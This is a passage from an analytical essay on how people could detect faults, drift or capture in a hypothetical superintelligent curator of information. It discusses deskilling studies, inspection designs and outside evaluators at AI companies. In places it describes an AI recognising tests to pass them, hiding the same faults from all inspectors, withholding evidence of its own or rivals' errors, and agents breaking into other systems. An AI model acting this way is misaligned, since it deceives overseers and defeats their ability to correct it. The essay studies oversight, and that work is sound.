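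In some fields, novices have no such test. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls these fields "cognitive islands" in a paper on how people depend on experts. Recognising an expert in them takes expertise, and outsiders can't use a connection to another field as a test. Ethics and art criticism are plausibly cognitive islands, but car repair isn't, because any driver can tell whether the car starts. Nguyen doesn't think people are helpless in such fields, but they may use poor judgement to choose poor experts, who then make their judgement worse.

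Medicine has many tests that outsiders can use, such as whether the patient survives. But a curator also has to decide how to weigh a longer life against a less painful one, and what people are better off not knowing. These questions are much closer to ethics. As the curator's knowledge moved further beyond human science, more technical subjects could also become islands, where only the curator could assess its own work.

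### Certifying a source by its own reports

If no outside test is available, people may be tempted to confirm the curator's reliability using what it has told them. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel illustrated the problem in 2000 with a driver named Roxanne, who trusts her fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. When it reads "full", she believes the tank is full. She can also see that the gauge reads "full", so she concludes that it was right on this occasion. After repeating this many times, she decides that the gauge is reliable, even though she has never checked the tank any other way.

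A driver who never looks in the tank and checks her fuel gauge only against its own readings will find it right every time. A gauge stuck on "full" would get the same perfect score, so the score is no evidence that hers works. Philosophers call this procedure bootstrapping. In 2002, Stewart Cohen raised a related problem for any theory that lets us learn from a source before we know the source is reliable. Such a theory seems to make it far too easy to know that the source is reliable.

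Most people would check a curator less crudely than Roxanne checked her gauge, by comparing its advice with textbooks, hospital statistics and what other patients said. But if the curator had filtered all of these, they would be repeating her mistake in a form that was harder to notice. The check is just as circular when engineers test an automated fact-checker against sources it has filtered.

Cohen's problem is also a problem for critics of the curator. If people may not trust a source until they have established that it is reliable, they may not trust their own eyes, because any test of eyesight uses the senses or memory. Zagzebski thinks everyone has to start by trusting their own faculties, even though they can't defend that trust without circularity. A defender could ask why people shouldn't trust the curator in the same way.

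Trusting a curator that nobody can check differs from trusting our senses, which we can partly check against one another. For example, a stick looks bent in water, but we can feel that it is straight. Nobody can take control of our eyesight to sell us drugs. We also have to rely on our senses, whereas people can choose whether to let one curator control everything they read.

### Relying on checks that other people make

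Hardly anyone has personally checked that a vaccine works or that a bridge is strong enough, yet it would be absurd to call people's trust in them unreasonable. It may therefore seem unfair to require checking before trusting a curator.

People who don't check an expert's work themselves usually rely on others being able to check it. Rival engineers can examine a bridge's design, and a journalist who finds a crack can publish photographs of it. Even if each of 10,000 doctors had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of investigating a drug in a given year, at least one of them would almost certainly do so. Patients can benefit from these investigations without knowing about them.

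The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has studied how people reason from the absence of news, as when someone rejects a rumour because "I would have heard about it by now". Grundmann argues similarly against trusting the doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, because we would have heard if doctors prescribed such quantities. This reasoning works if somebody would probably have found out, has had time to report it, and could get the report to us. A curator could make it fail by withholding what doctors found, even if all 10,000 of them were free to investigate.

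People sometimes trust experts whose work they can't inspect, such as analysts in an intelligence agency. In many democracies, legislators or judges with access to secret material can check some of what these analysts do. The public can then rely on those overseers, provided that the agency doesn't decide what they see. If it does, the overseers' approval is much weaker evidence that the analysts are doing their work properly.

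A curator's users might also rely on tests that outsiders carried out before it took control of what people read. Those tests would be good evidence that the curator was sound when it started, but they wouldn't show that it was still sound years later, and users would have no independent estimate of how often new faults arise.

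## Would people recognise a fault if the evidence reached them?

Suppose someone leaks the withheld liver reports after the curator has filtered medical information for forty years. Doctors who never noticed that reports were missing might still understand them at once. But forty years of curation could also have changed how doctors interpret evidence, so that they could read every report without realising that it pointed to a fault.

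### The skill to read the reports

To decide whether a drug damaged patients' livers, a doctor has to interpret tissue samples, compare doses and dates, and rule out alcohol and viruses as causes. If the curator has done this work for decades, the doctor may have had little practice at it.

Researchers have studied doctors who used AI for a few months, though that AI was much simpler than a superintelligence and nobody has observed forty years of reliance on one. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on, so the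 same doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

The study compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the AI arrived. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent.

This doesn't establish that the AI caused the drop, because the study included no comparable doctors who worked without it over the same months. Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for differences they hadn't recorded. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they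 had been highest, as tends to happen after an unusually good spell. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination stayed about the same.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill through using AI. A later Norwegian trial tested for such a loss and did not find one. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

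| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first stage and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. That is plausible but unproven. The Norwegian trial also had no group that never used AI, and the less experienced doctors could have improved simply through practice. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is wide enough that their odds of finding a polyp could have fallen by almost a quarter.

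A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, is closer to the Polish one because its doctors also worked both with and without AI throughout. *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers' 2026 letter defending the study, reports that detection held up "without evidence of deskilling". But the study ran for three years, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

Controlled experiments outside medicine have found that people's unaided performance drops almost immediately after they use AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a reading test with 168 people, about half of whom had an AI to help them at first. On the last three problems, when nobody had help, those who had lost the AI solved 76 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for the others. Those who had lost the AI also skipped more problems. Reading takes years to learn and one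 experiment can hardly erase it, so they had probably become less willing to make the effort.

Skilled people can also miss a machine's errors because they trust it too much while using it. Psychologists call this automation bias, and the classic studies, in the 1990s, used flight simulators. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports that professional pilots had an error rate of around 55 per cent when they could have caught the automation's mistake by checking information in front of them. The pilots who erred knew how to read their instruments but didn't check them.

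In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from skill reallocation, where people practise a task less because a tool reliably does it, and do other work instead. They think reallocation is harmless as long as institutions preserve the skills people need when the tool fails. Doctors who asked the curator to interpret the leaked reports would be showing automation bias, and might do much better if they read the reports themselves. Doctors who had spent decades on other work would need retraining first.

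These studies mostly measure how people who already have a skill perform after using AI. The Polish doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience to draw on. After forty years of curation, most working doctors would have trained under the curator, and many would never have learned to investigate a drug without it.

### Nothing to compare the reports with

Suppose the leaked file shows 300 liver failures a year among 100,000 patients on the drug. Even a skilled doctor can't tell whether that is a lot unless she knows how many of these patients would have had liver failure anyway. The drug has tripled the risk if that number is 100, and hasn't changed it if the number is 300. But if the curator never let other treatments become known, almost everyone with the disease takes this drug, so nobody knows that number.

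The Polish study shows how much a comparison with earlier results can matter. Once the AI was in use, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients with its help and 22.4 per cent without it, so the AI seemed to improve their work. But they had found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before it was introduced, so even the aided examinations look no better than the earlier ones, and possibly worse. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made less careful. The doubts about the Polish figures apply here too, but without the earlier figure nobody could ask whether the aided examinations were better than those done before the AI was introduced.

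The British navy lost the ability to tell whether its scurvy remedy worked, though nobody censored the evidence. From 1795, it gave sailors lemon juice, which prevents scurvy. In the 1860s, it switched to Caribbean limes, whose juice contained far less vitamin C. Hardly anyone noticed the difference, because steamships had made most voyages too short for scurvy to develop. When men on an Arctic expedition in 1875 fell ill despite taking lime juice, many doctors began to doubt that citrus fruit prevented scurvy, and some later blamed tainted meat. In 1907, two Norwegian researchers gave guinea pigs scurvy by feeding them grain, so scientists could again compare foods directly.

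Doctors with the leaked file could also take a random group of patients off the drug and compare them with patients still taking it. But if the liver damage takes ten years to appear, they would have to wait ten years for the result. Studying patients who had already stopped the drug on their own would be quicker, but those patients might differ in other ways, for instance because they were already ill.

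### Warnings given in advance

The curator might have prepared people for the leak by telling them for years that some people will claim the drug destroys livers, but that the drug is safe. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this evidential preemption, in which a speaker tries to weaken other people's evidence before it arrives. This differs from the preemption in the previous section, where a person sets aside her own reasons in favour of an authority's.

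Begby (2021) argues in *Evidential Preemption* that whenever it is rational to accept what someone tells you, it is also rational to accept their warning about what others will say. For example, if you trust the curator's claim that a drug is safe, you are trusting it to have weighed all the evidence, including the evidence its critics will cite. He also argues that evidence changes our minds less when we expect it, and a warning makes us expect it. If he is right, people in a cult or an echo chamber could dismiss good evidence without reasoning badly.

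Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, replies that the warning is itself evidence of disagreement. If you ask a stranger the time and she answers 2 PM but adds that others might say 4 PM, you should trust her less than if she had just said 2 PM. If someone later tells you it is 4 PM, you may not need to change your mind further, but only because you should already have allowed for the disagreement.

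Begby thinks warnings need some background story about why others would be wrong, and there is no such story when the subject is the time of day. Butzer therefore considers a controversial court ruling instead, and finds that a passer-by's warning about it gives you no more reason to dismiss what others say. A law professor's warning might let you ignore what people in a bar say about the ruling, but your trust in the professor would have let you do that without the warning.

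Another critic, Thomas Kelly, imagines two equally good experts who each warn you about the other. If a coin toss decides whom you meet first, it seems absurd that the toss should also decide what you ought to believe. Begby concedes this case but maintains that a warning can work when you have good reason to trust the speaker and know nothing about the person they warn you about. Butzer answers that you should still lower your confidence, even if only slightly, when you learn that this person disagrees.

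A patient who hears about the leak would be in the situation Begby has in mind, since she knows the curator well and doesn't know the leaker at all. Butzer's view offers her little more protection, because he accepts that someone with good evidence that one source is much better than the others may discount the others, with or without a warning. If every record she has seen makes the curator look excellent, then on either view she could reasonably dismiss the leak.

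The figures below are invented to illustrate what the warning adds. Suppose she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the curator is hiding a harm. If it is, there is an 80 per cent chance that genuine reports will leak, and if it isn't, there is a 2 per cent chance that someone will leak convincing forgeries. Without a warning, a leak should raise her estimate of the chance of a hidden harm to 68 per cent.

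Suppose the curator warns her that forgeries are coming. A curator that was hiding a harm would give this warning 90 per cent of the time. A sound curator would give it only when it had reason to expect forgeries, which is one time in forty, and forgeries would follow four out of five of its warnings. The warning alone should raise the probability she gives to a hidden harm to about 65 per cent, and the leak then barely changes it. The curator gains almost nothing by warning her, as Butzer would predict.

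But suppose she believes that forgeries would appear 24 per cent of the time even if the drug were safe. A leak then raises her estimate only to about 15 per cent, and a warning beforehand barely changes that result. So the curator's main protection is her belief that forgeries are common, which she probably got from the curator.

Specific warnings also have a drawback for a curator that wants to hide something. If it tells people to ignore claims about liver damage, they learn that somebody has made such claims. A general warning that enemies will attack its medical advice avoids this, but gives people less reason to dismiss a detailed file.

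### Standards learned from the curator

Doctors could read the reports skilfully and still reach the wrong conclusion if they had learned from the curator how to judge them. Suppose the curator's textbooks teach that a drug can cause liver failure only within thirty days of the first dose, and most of the failures in the leaked file came after six months. Doctors would blame those failures on the disease, and the best-trained doctors would do so most consistently. More of this training would entrench the error, although more training would help if the doctors lacked skill.

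The curator could have taught the rule without meaning to deceive anyone, because it misunderstood the drug and believed the rule was correct. The rule might also sound sensible, much as doctors today have good reasons for treating individual case reports as weak evidence.

*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) suggests that something similar could happen to people who use chatbots for a long time. It uses "cognitive drift" to mean gradual changes in what people believe, how confident they need to be before acting, and what they regard as adequate evidence. People are probably unaware of these changes, and can pass them on to friends and relatives who don't use AI. The paper proposes a research framework and has no new data on how often this drift happens.

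Chatbots that adapt to their users could push different people in different directions, and people might notice this when they argued with each other. If everyone learned from a single curator, their standards could all shift together, and they would have no disagreements to reveal the change.

People could still test a standard on a case they already understood. The diabetes drug troglitazone, which came off the American market in 2000, often damaged the liver only after several months. A doctor who read an old account of the drug would see that the thirty-day rule would have cleared it, even though it killed people. But she would have to find that account and trust it more than her textbook.

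### Temporary lapses and lasting losses

Some evidence is easy to understand whatever people have learned. If the leak includes a message from the drug's manufacturer ordering the curator to hold back liver reports until sales recover, any patient can see what is wrong. Nobody needs statistics to recognise the danger of a drug that kills half its users within a week. A small increase in risk is much harder to recognise, and so is an honest mistake that left no incriminating messages. A leak is therefore more likely to reveal capture than a subtle error of judgement.

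It may also be enough for a few people to understand the difficult evidence. Twenty specialists could study the file on everyone's behalf, but other people would have to believe them over the curator. That would be easier if the specialists made a prediction that others could check. For example, they might predict that patients with abnormal liver tests would improve within weeks of stopping the drug, which any clinic could check.

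If nobody can read the evidence at first, people may be able to relearn how. The Norwegian trial is mildly encouraging, since the doctors did about as well after the AI was removed as they had before using it. But they had used it for months rather than decades, and they still had colleagues, textbooks and patients to learn from.

People have recovered skills after much longer gaps when the right records survived. The ability to read Egyptian hieroglyphs died out around the fifth century, and Jean-François Champollion recovered it in the 1820s. He had the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same decree in Egyptian and Greek, and he knew Coptic, a later form of the Egyptian language. Scholars have many inscriptions in Linear A, a script from ancient Crete, but no such parallel text, and nobody has deciphered the script. Similarly, to interpret the raw liver reports, doctors might need old case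 files that include the diagnosis, or a textbook from before the curator. If the curator held the only copies, it could have altered or deleted them.

People can learn a skill much faster from living experts than by reconstructing it from documents. A doctor who qualified at 25, just before the curator took over, would be 65 after forty years. She might be out of practice, but she could still show younger doctors how to investigate a drug and tell them which rules had changed. After eighty years, almost no one who qualified before the curator took over would be alive.

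People also need enough time after the leak. If the curator regains control within a week, people can't finish a ten-year trial, though they may manage to hide copies of the file. If access lasts, they can retrain doctors and collect new comparisons, but patients will continue to be harmed in the meantime.

People can relearn a skill only if humans once had it. A superintelligent curator might discover treatments that depend on biology no human has ever understood. If it misjudged one, no retired doctor could explain the evidence and no old textbook would cover it. People would have to learn the subject for the first time, perhaps from teaching material the curator had written.

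## What arrangements would keep the curator's faults detectable?

People can detect a fault in the curator only if a channel independent of the curator carries some trace of the fault to someone competent to interpret it. Each kind of fault needs a channel whose contents would change if that fault were present. For example, a hospital that counts its own liver deaths could reveal a mistake about the drug, but not a takeover that has yet to harm a patient.

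| Fault | A trace it could leave | Who could hold the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Liver failures rise in towns where doctors prescribe the drug | Hospitals that keep their own records |
| Value drift | The curator decides old cases differently from before | A body that stored the cases and the original decisions |
| Capture | Someone gains access to the curator or starts giving it new orders | Its staff, the courts or a rival company |

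Value drift is the hardest fault to detect. The body could give the curator its old cases again and compare the answers, but a changed answer might only mean that the curator has learned more medicine. The curator might also recognise the test and answer as it used to. Models already show this ability to recognise tests, which is called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists it among the reasons that testing a finished model just before release isn't enough.

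### Publishing the rules

The least demanding proposal is to publish the filtering policy and keep the withheld items secret. Critics could then object to a bad rule without seeing any of those items.

Immanuel Kant proposed a test of this kind in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. A plan is unjust if I have to hide its principle because everyone would resist the plan if they knew the principle. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls likewise required that people choosing principles of justice assume that everyone will know them.

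The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought, in *The Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), that an action could be right if someone did it secretly, even if doing it openly or recommending it to others would be wrong because the example might do harm. He added that people should keep this doctrine fairly quiet.

A curator could probably announce that it withholds reports that would needlessly frighten patients off a useful drug. Patients could know this and still be spared the fright, and many might approve. But if the curator announced that it withholds evidence of its own errors to keep people's trust, it would defeat the purpose, because people would no longer find a lack of reported errors reassuring. Sidgwick could reply that the curator should then follow the rule in secret if doing so helps people. But the curator may be wrong about whether it helps, and secrecy would prevent critics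 from pointing out the mistake.

Publishing the curator's policy mainly helps critics find mistakes in the rules themselves. If the policy counted liver failure as a side effect only when it occurred within thirty days of the first dose, a doctor who remembered troglitazone could object. But the policy alone wouldn't show critics that the curator had misapplied a good rule, and a drifted or captured curator could follow a different policy without changing the published one.

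Publishing the filtering policy also helps people who want to get harmful material past the filter, and a precise policy can reveal the information it is meant to withhold. Patients who read "We withhold reports of liver damage from this drug" would learn nearly everything being withheld, but critics would learn almost nothing from a vaguer policy such as "We withhold misleading medical claims."

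### A sealed record

Critics would have more evidence if the curator recorded everything it withheld and why. A small body could read the record immediately, and everyone else could read it after thirty years, much as governments open their archives. An honestly mistaken curator would include the liver reports in the record without suspecting that they were evidence of its mistake. The body might also notice drift if the curator's reasons changed over the years, or capture if its exclusions began to favour one manufacturer.

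The public opening would come too late for patients taking the drug now. It might deter some people from seizing the curator, but not those who expected to be dead or still in control when the record was opened. The record would also gather the most dangerous material in one place, where a single break-in could expose it all.

The record's main weakness is that the curator writes it. Cryptography can partly address this. The curator could publish a short digital fingerprint of each entry when filing it, and if anyone changed the entry later, the fingerprint would no longer match. But the fingerprints wouldn't show whether the curator had filed everything.

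Receipts could help reveal missing reports. Every doctor who submits a report would get one, and the body would pick receipts at random and check that each report appeared either in public or in the sealed record. If one report in a hundred were missing from both, a check of 300 receipts would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But nobody would have a receipt for something the curator discovered with its own instruments and never filed.

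The amount of material is also a problem. If the curator withheld a million items a day and an inspector could read 200, reading everything would take 5,000 inspectors. A smaller body would have to read only a sample or let AI do much of the reading.

### What two inspectors can estimate

Inspectors who can't read everything can sometimes estimate how much they have missed. Ecologists estimate how many fish they haven't caught by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

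Suppose two inspectors search the record separately. The first finds 30 faults and the second finds 40, with 20 on both lists. The second inspector therefore found 20 of the first one's 30, or two thirds. If she found two thirds of all the faults, her 40 are two thirds of 60. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap:

$$\frac{30\times 40}{20}=60.$$

Together the inspectors found 30 + 40 − 20 = 50 different faults, so about 10 remain unfound.

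Now suppose the curator has hidden another 60 faults from both inspectors. Their lists don't change, so the estimate stays at 60. The true number is 120, and 70 faults remain unfound instead of 10.

The formula assumes that each inspector had some chance of finding every fault, and that the faults one inspector found were no more likely than others to be found by the second. But both inspectors will tend to find the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones, so the estimate can be too low even if nobody hides anything. If the curator hid different faults from each inspector, the lists would overlap less and the estimate would usually be too high, which might prompt a wider search. A curator that wanted to look sound would do better to hide the same faults from both.

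An inspector with independent access could correct the estimate. Suppose a third inspector works from hospital files that the curator doesn't control and finds a random 24 of the 120 faults. On average, 10 of these will be among the 50 that the first two found. The estimate becomes 24 × 50 / 10 = 120, the true number. Ten more inspectors who saw only what the curator allowed would keep missing the same 60 faults. Everitt and colleagues' result about corrupted rewards similarly implies that extra data helps only if it isn't all corrupted in the same way.

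### Outside evaluators at AI companies

AI developers already decide what outside inspectors see. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. The promise came after both companies' AI models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The companies hold most of the evidence about their own models, though they don't decide what the public may learn in general.

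METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the widest access at Anthropic. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees can use internal systems much as the company's own risk assessors do. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions publicly, without revealing what they cover. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access need the company's approval to publish.

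This kind of access can lead to public disagreement. METR read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, along with other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

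The public still couldn't check most of METR's reasoning. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to list important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore knew that evidence was missing, which a curator's users might not know, but they had to trust METR about what that evidence showed.

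Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this isn't good enough while the science is so young. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI would try to undermine human control, so an evaluator's verdict depends heavily on judgement that outsiders can't examine. Cotra doubts that anyone can develop safety standards on that basis. A small body reading a superintelligence's record would probably have even fewer settled methods.

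OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the evaluators' team members and choose which staff they speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research, one of the four, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised.

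An earlier investigation shows how much inspectors depend on the records they receive. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined how OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit, after pointing out gaps. A superintelligence could leave gaps that are much harder to spot. The investigators also acknowledged that they worried about deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this affected how they edited and redacted their report.

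One group had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though it considered their judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. People inspecting a superintelligence would need such help even more. If their AI tools had learned medicine from the curator, the tools might overlook the same evidence the curator had overlooked.

All this access depends on the companies' continued agreement. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI executives signed in September, calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for broad access, independent control of findings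 and protection from retaliation. A body that inspected a curator would need these terms in place before the curator became powerful enough to refuse them.

### Patrols and alarms

The inspectors described so far search for faults. They could instead wait for complaints, which usually takes less work. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared these approaches in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), a paper about how the US Congress supervises government agencies.

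In what McCubbins and Schwartz call police-patrol oversight, Congress routinely examines a sample of an agency's work. In fire-alarm oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups ways to complain and steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress has good reason to prefer fire alarms, because with patrols it spends much of its time on decisions that have upset nobody and can still miss decisions that have upset people.

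Complaints work well when people know what harmed them. Suppose 300 patients on the drug suffer liver failure. If each has a 5 per cent chance of suspecting the drug and complaining, at least one complaint is almost certain. If filtering reduces that chance to one in 100,000, the chance of any complaint is only 0.3 per cent. An inspector who examines the files of randomly chosen patients doesn't need any of them to suspect the drug.

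A filter therefore tends to disable complaints before it disables routine inspection. Routine inspection fails once the curator can choose which files the inspectors see, or once the inspectors no longer recognise what they are looking at.

People may also know about a problem and be afraid to report it. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Whoever is right, employees will probably talk less to evaluators if they think it could get them fired. This matters most for detecting capture, because the people who work with the curator may be the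 only ones who see it happen.

Inspectors can reduce this problem by interviewing staff at random. An employee who only answered an inspector's questions would attract less suspicion than one who asked for a meeting.

### An opponent who sees what the curator withholds

In court, a lawyer who wants to use a piece of evidence has an incentive to fight its exclusion, so the court doesn't rely on a neutral inspector to find every wrongful exclusion. People could appoint an official opponent to challenge the curator's exclusions in the same way. The opponent would see each excluded item and could argue before a judge for its release.

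*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) helps explain why this might work. With a single seller, buyers learn everything only if they assume the worst about whatever the seller leaves out, and people in experiments often don't. The paper shows that competition can replace this scepticism. Suppose the parties know the facts, can prove them and can't lie, and that whenever a judge is about to decide wrongly, at least one party would benefit from correcting her. The judge will then reach the decision she would have made with all the facts, even if she believes whatever the parties tell her.

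The opponent would need access to the withheld items and an incentive to release the important ones. If it earned a bonus for every exclusion it overturned, it might focus on easy cases and neglect the liver reports. Hearings would be slow, and each one would give more people a chance to leak something dangerous. An opponent would be most useful against mistakes and against exclusions that plainly served a captor. It might miss drift that appeared only as a slight bias across thousands of decisions.

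The rules of the hearing also matter. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models a plaintiff who has one or two pieces of evidence. The second piece, if it exists, settles the case, so the plaintiff hides it when it is unfavourable. The defendant's lawyer then cross-examines the plaintiff to try to convince the judge that evidence is missing. This exposes some real omissions but also makes some honest plaintiffs look dishonest.

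Invented figures show why this needn't help the judge. Suppose 100 plaintiffs present a single piece of evidence and 70 of them deserve to win. Without cross-examination, the judge finds for all of them and is wrong 30 times. The lawyer wants to discredit as many plaintiffs as possible, so he chooses questions that leave the judge exactly undecided about those who do badly, and when she is undecided she finds for the defendant. If 20 undeserving and 20 deserving plaintiffs do badly, she wrongly rejects the 20 deserving ones and wrongly finds for the 10 undeserving plaintiffs who did well, so she still makes 30 errors.

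In the model, too, cross-examination leaves the rate of error unchanged for a given amount of evidence. But plaintiffs win less often, so they put less effort into finding evidence, and judgments get worse overall. The result improves if the plaintiff's own lawyer can then ask further questions, called redirect examination. This rescues more honest plaintiffs than dishonest ones, so for a given amount of evidence the judge makes fewer errors than she would without any cross-examination. But plaintiffs still have less reason to look for evidence, so Fluet and Lanzi can't conclude that the full procedure is always better.

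In a hearing about the liver reports, the curator might be the most skilful cross-examiner anyone had ever faced. It could make a careful doctor look confused, and other doctors who expected the same treatment might stop collecting reports. The doctor's side would need a chance to correct that impression, or the judge would have to do the questioning, which Fluet and Lanzi consider a possible substitute.

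### Several curators

If people could consult several curators, a report that one withheld might reach them through another. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* proposes going further by treating AI as only one intermediary among many human ones, all free to contest one another's claims. Consulting several curators could also reveal a mistake that only one had made, or show that a manufacturer had captured one but not the rest.

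However, agreement between sources can be misleading. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) describes a search for how the chance of having twins changes with the mother's age. Google's AI answer and another automatic answer further down the page gave the same surprisingly high percentages for women over 35 because both had taken them from the same web page. Both answers left out that the figures covered only women who had used assisted reproduction, and that the rate for younger women was even higher.

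In a second search, about folate in pregnancy, two answers from different sources differed by a factor of ten. The gap was large enough that the searcher opened both pages and found that one recommendation was only for higher-risk pregnancies. Several curators would help most when they disagreed enough to prompt this kind of check.

Suppose each of three curators has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging a drug. If their errors are independent, all three will misjudge it one time in a million. But if half of each curator's errors come from a medical database that they all use, all three will misjudge it about one time in 200. A fourth or fifth curator that used the same database would hardly lower that rate.

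Curators could also protect one another, even without agreeing to. News that one superintelligent curator had made a serious error might reduce people's trust in all of them. A curator that withheld evidence of its own errors to preserve useful trust would then have the same reason to withhold evidence of its rivals' errors. But curators competing for users could also gain by exposing one another, and it is hard to predict which incentive would be stronger.

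This proposal has a serious drawback for dangerous material, because a weapon design becomes available as soon as the most permissive curator releases it. If the curators agreed on a common list of banned material to prevent this, everything on the list would again be subject to a single filter.

### Evidence about the curator itself

Another proposal would let a curator filter any subject except itself. It could decide what people learn about drugs, but not what they learn about its errors, its aims or the people who control it.

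This exempt category is hard to define. One definition would cover anything that mentions the curator. An order from the manufacturer to the curator would get through, but a report of liver damage wouldn't, because it mentions only a patient and a drug. A broader definition would cover anything that bears on whether the curator has judged correctly. That would include the liver reports, but also evidence on every other question the curator has decided, leaving almost nothing to filter.

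The broad definition also has a loophole. Someone could attach a weapon design to a complaint that the curator was wrong to withhold it, then claim that both were evidence about the curator. The rule would have to require releasing the complaint without the design.

People could instead list the exempt sources in advance, such as every change to the curator's programming, every instruction from the people who run it, its own list of errors, and hospital counts of deaths and illnesses. Anyone can tell whether a document is a hospital's death count without knowing what it implies about the curator. Such a list would work well against capture. The hospital figures could also reveal large mistakes, and the programming changes could reveal some drift. But the list would miss a mistake that harmed patients in a way nobody had thought to count.

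Exempting these sources would add little risk, since death counts and records of instructions seldom contain anything dangerous. But someone has to update the list and decide doubtful cases, and if the curator did this, it would again be filtering evidence about itself.

### Choices that users can reverse

Readers could also do some of the checking. Glassman and colleagues observe that, under existing design guidelines, developers should let users dismiss or change what an AI has done. Users can do this only if they notice that the AI made a choice and know enough to judge it. For example, readers who don't know that a detail is missing have no reason to press a button that restores it.

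One alternative to summarizing a document is to show all of it, with the less important words in fainter text. People can read faster by following the darker words and can still see the rest. Glassman and colleagues consider this the only existing design that fully meets their aims. A curator could similarly show the liver reports in grey, with a note on why it thought them misleading.

A doctor who read the text the curator had greyed out might recognise her own patient's symptoms and so find a mistake the curator couldn't see. Users' reversals of the curator's choices would also be evidence of possible faults, so someone independent of the curator should count them. If doctors restored reports about one drug ten times as often as reports about others, someone should investigate.

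Greying out text works much better for a page than for a library. Few people would read millions of grey reports, and the Beijing students ignored foreign news that was freely available to them. A captured curator could also grey out the important reports along with thousands of dull ones. Glassman and colleagues note that adding another AI to point out important omissions doesn't solve the problem, because users would then have to check that AI's choices too. Greying out a weapon design gives no protection, since people can still read it.

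### Dangerous designs and upsetting truths

The main objection to all these channels is that they let in the material the curator was there to keep out. If patients do misread the liver reports, an open channel will cause the scare the curator wanted to prevent. This objection is more serious for some kinds of material than for others.

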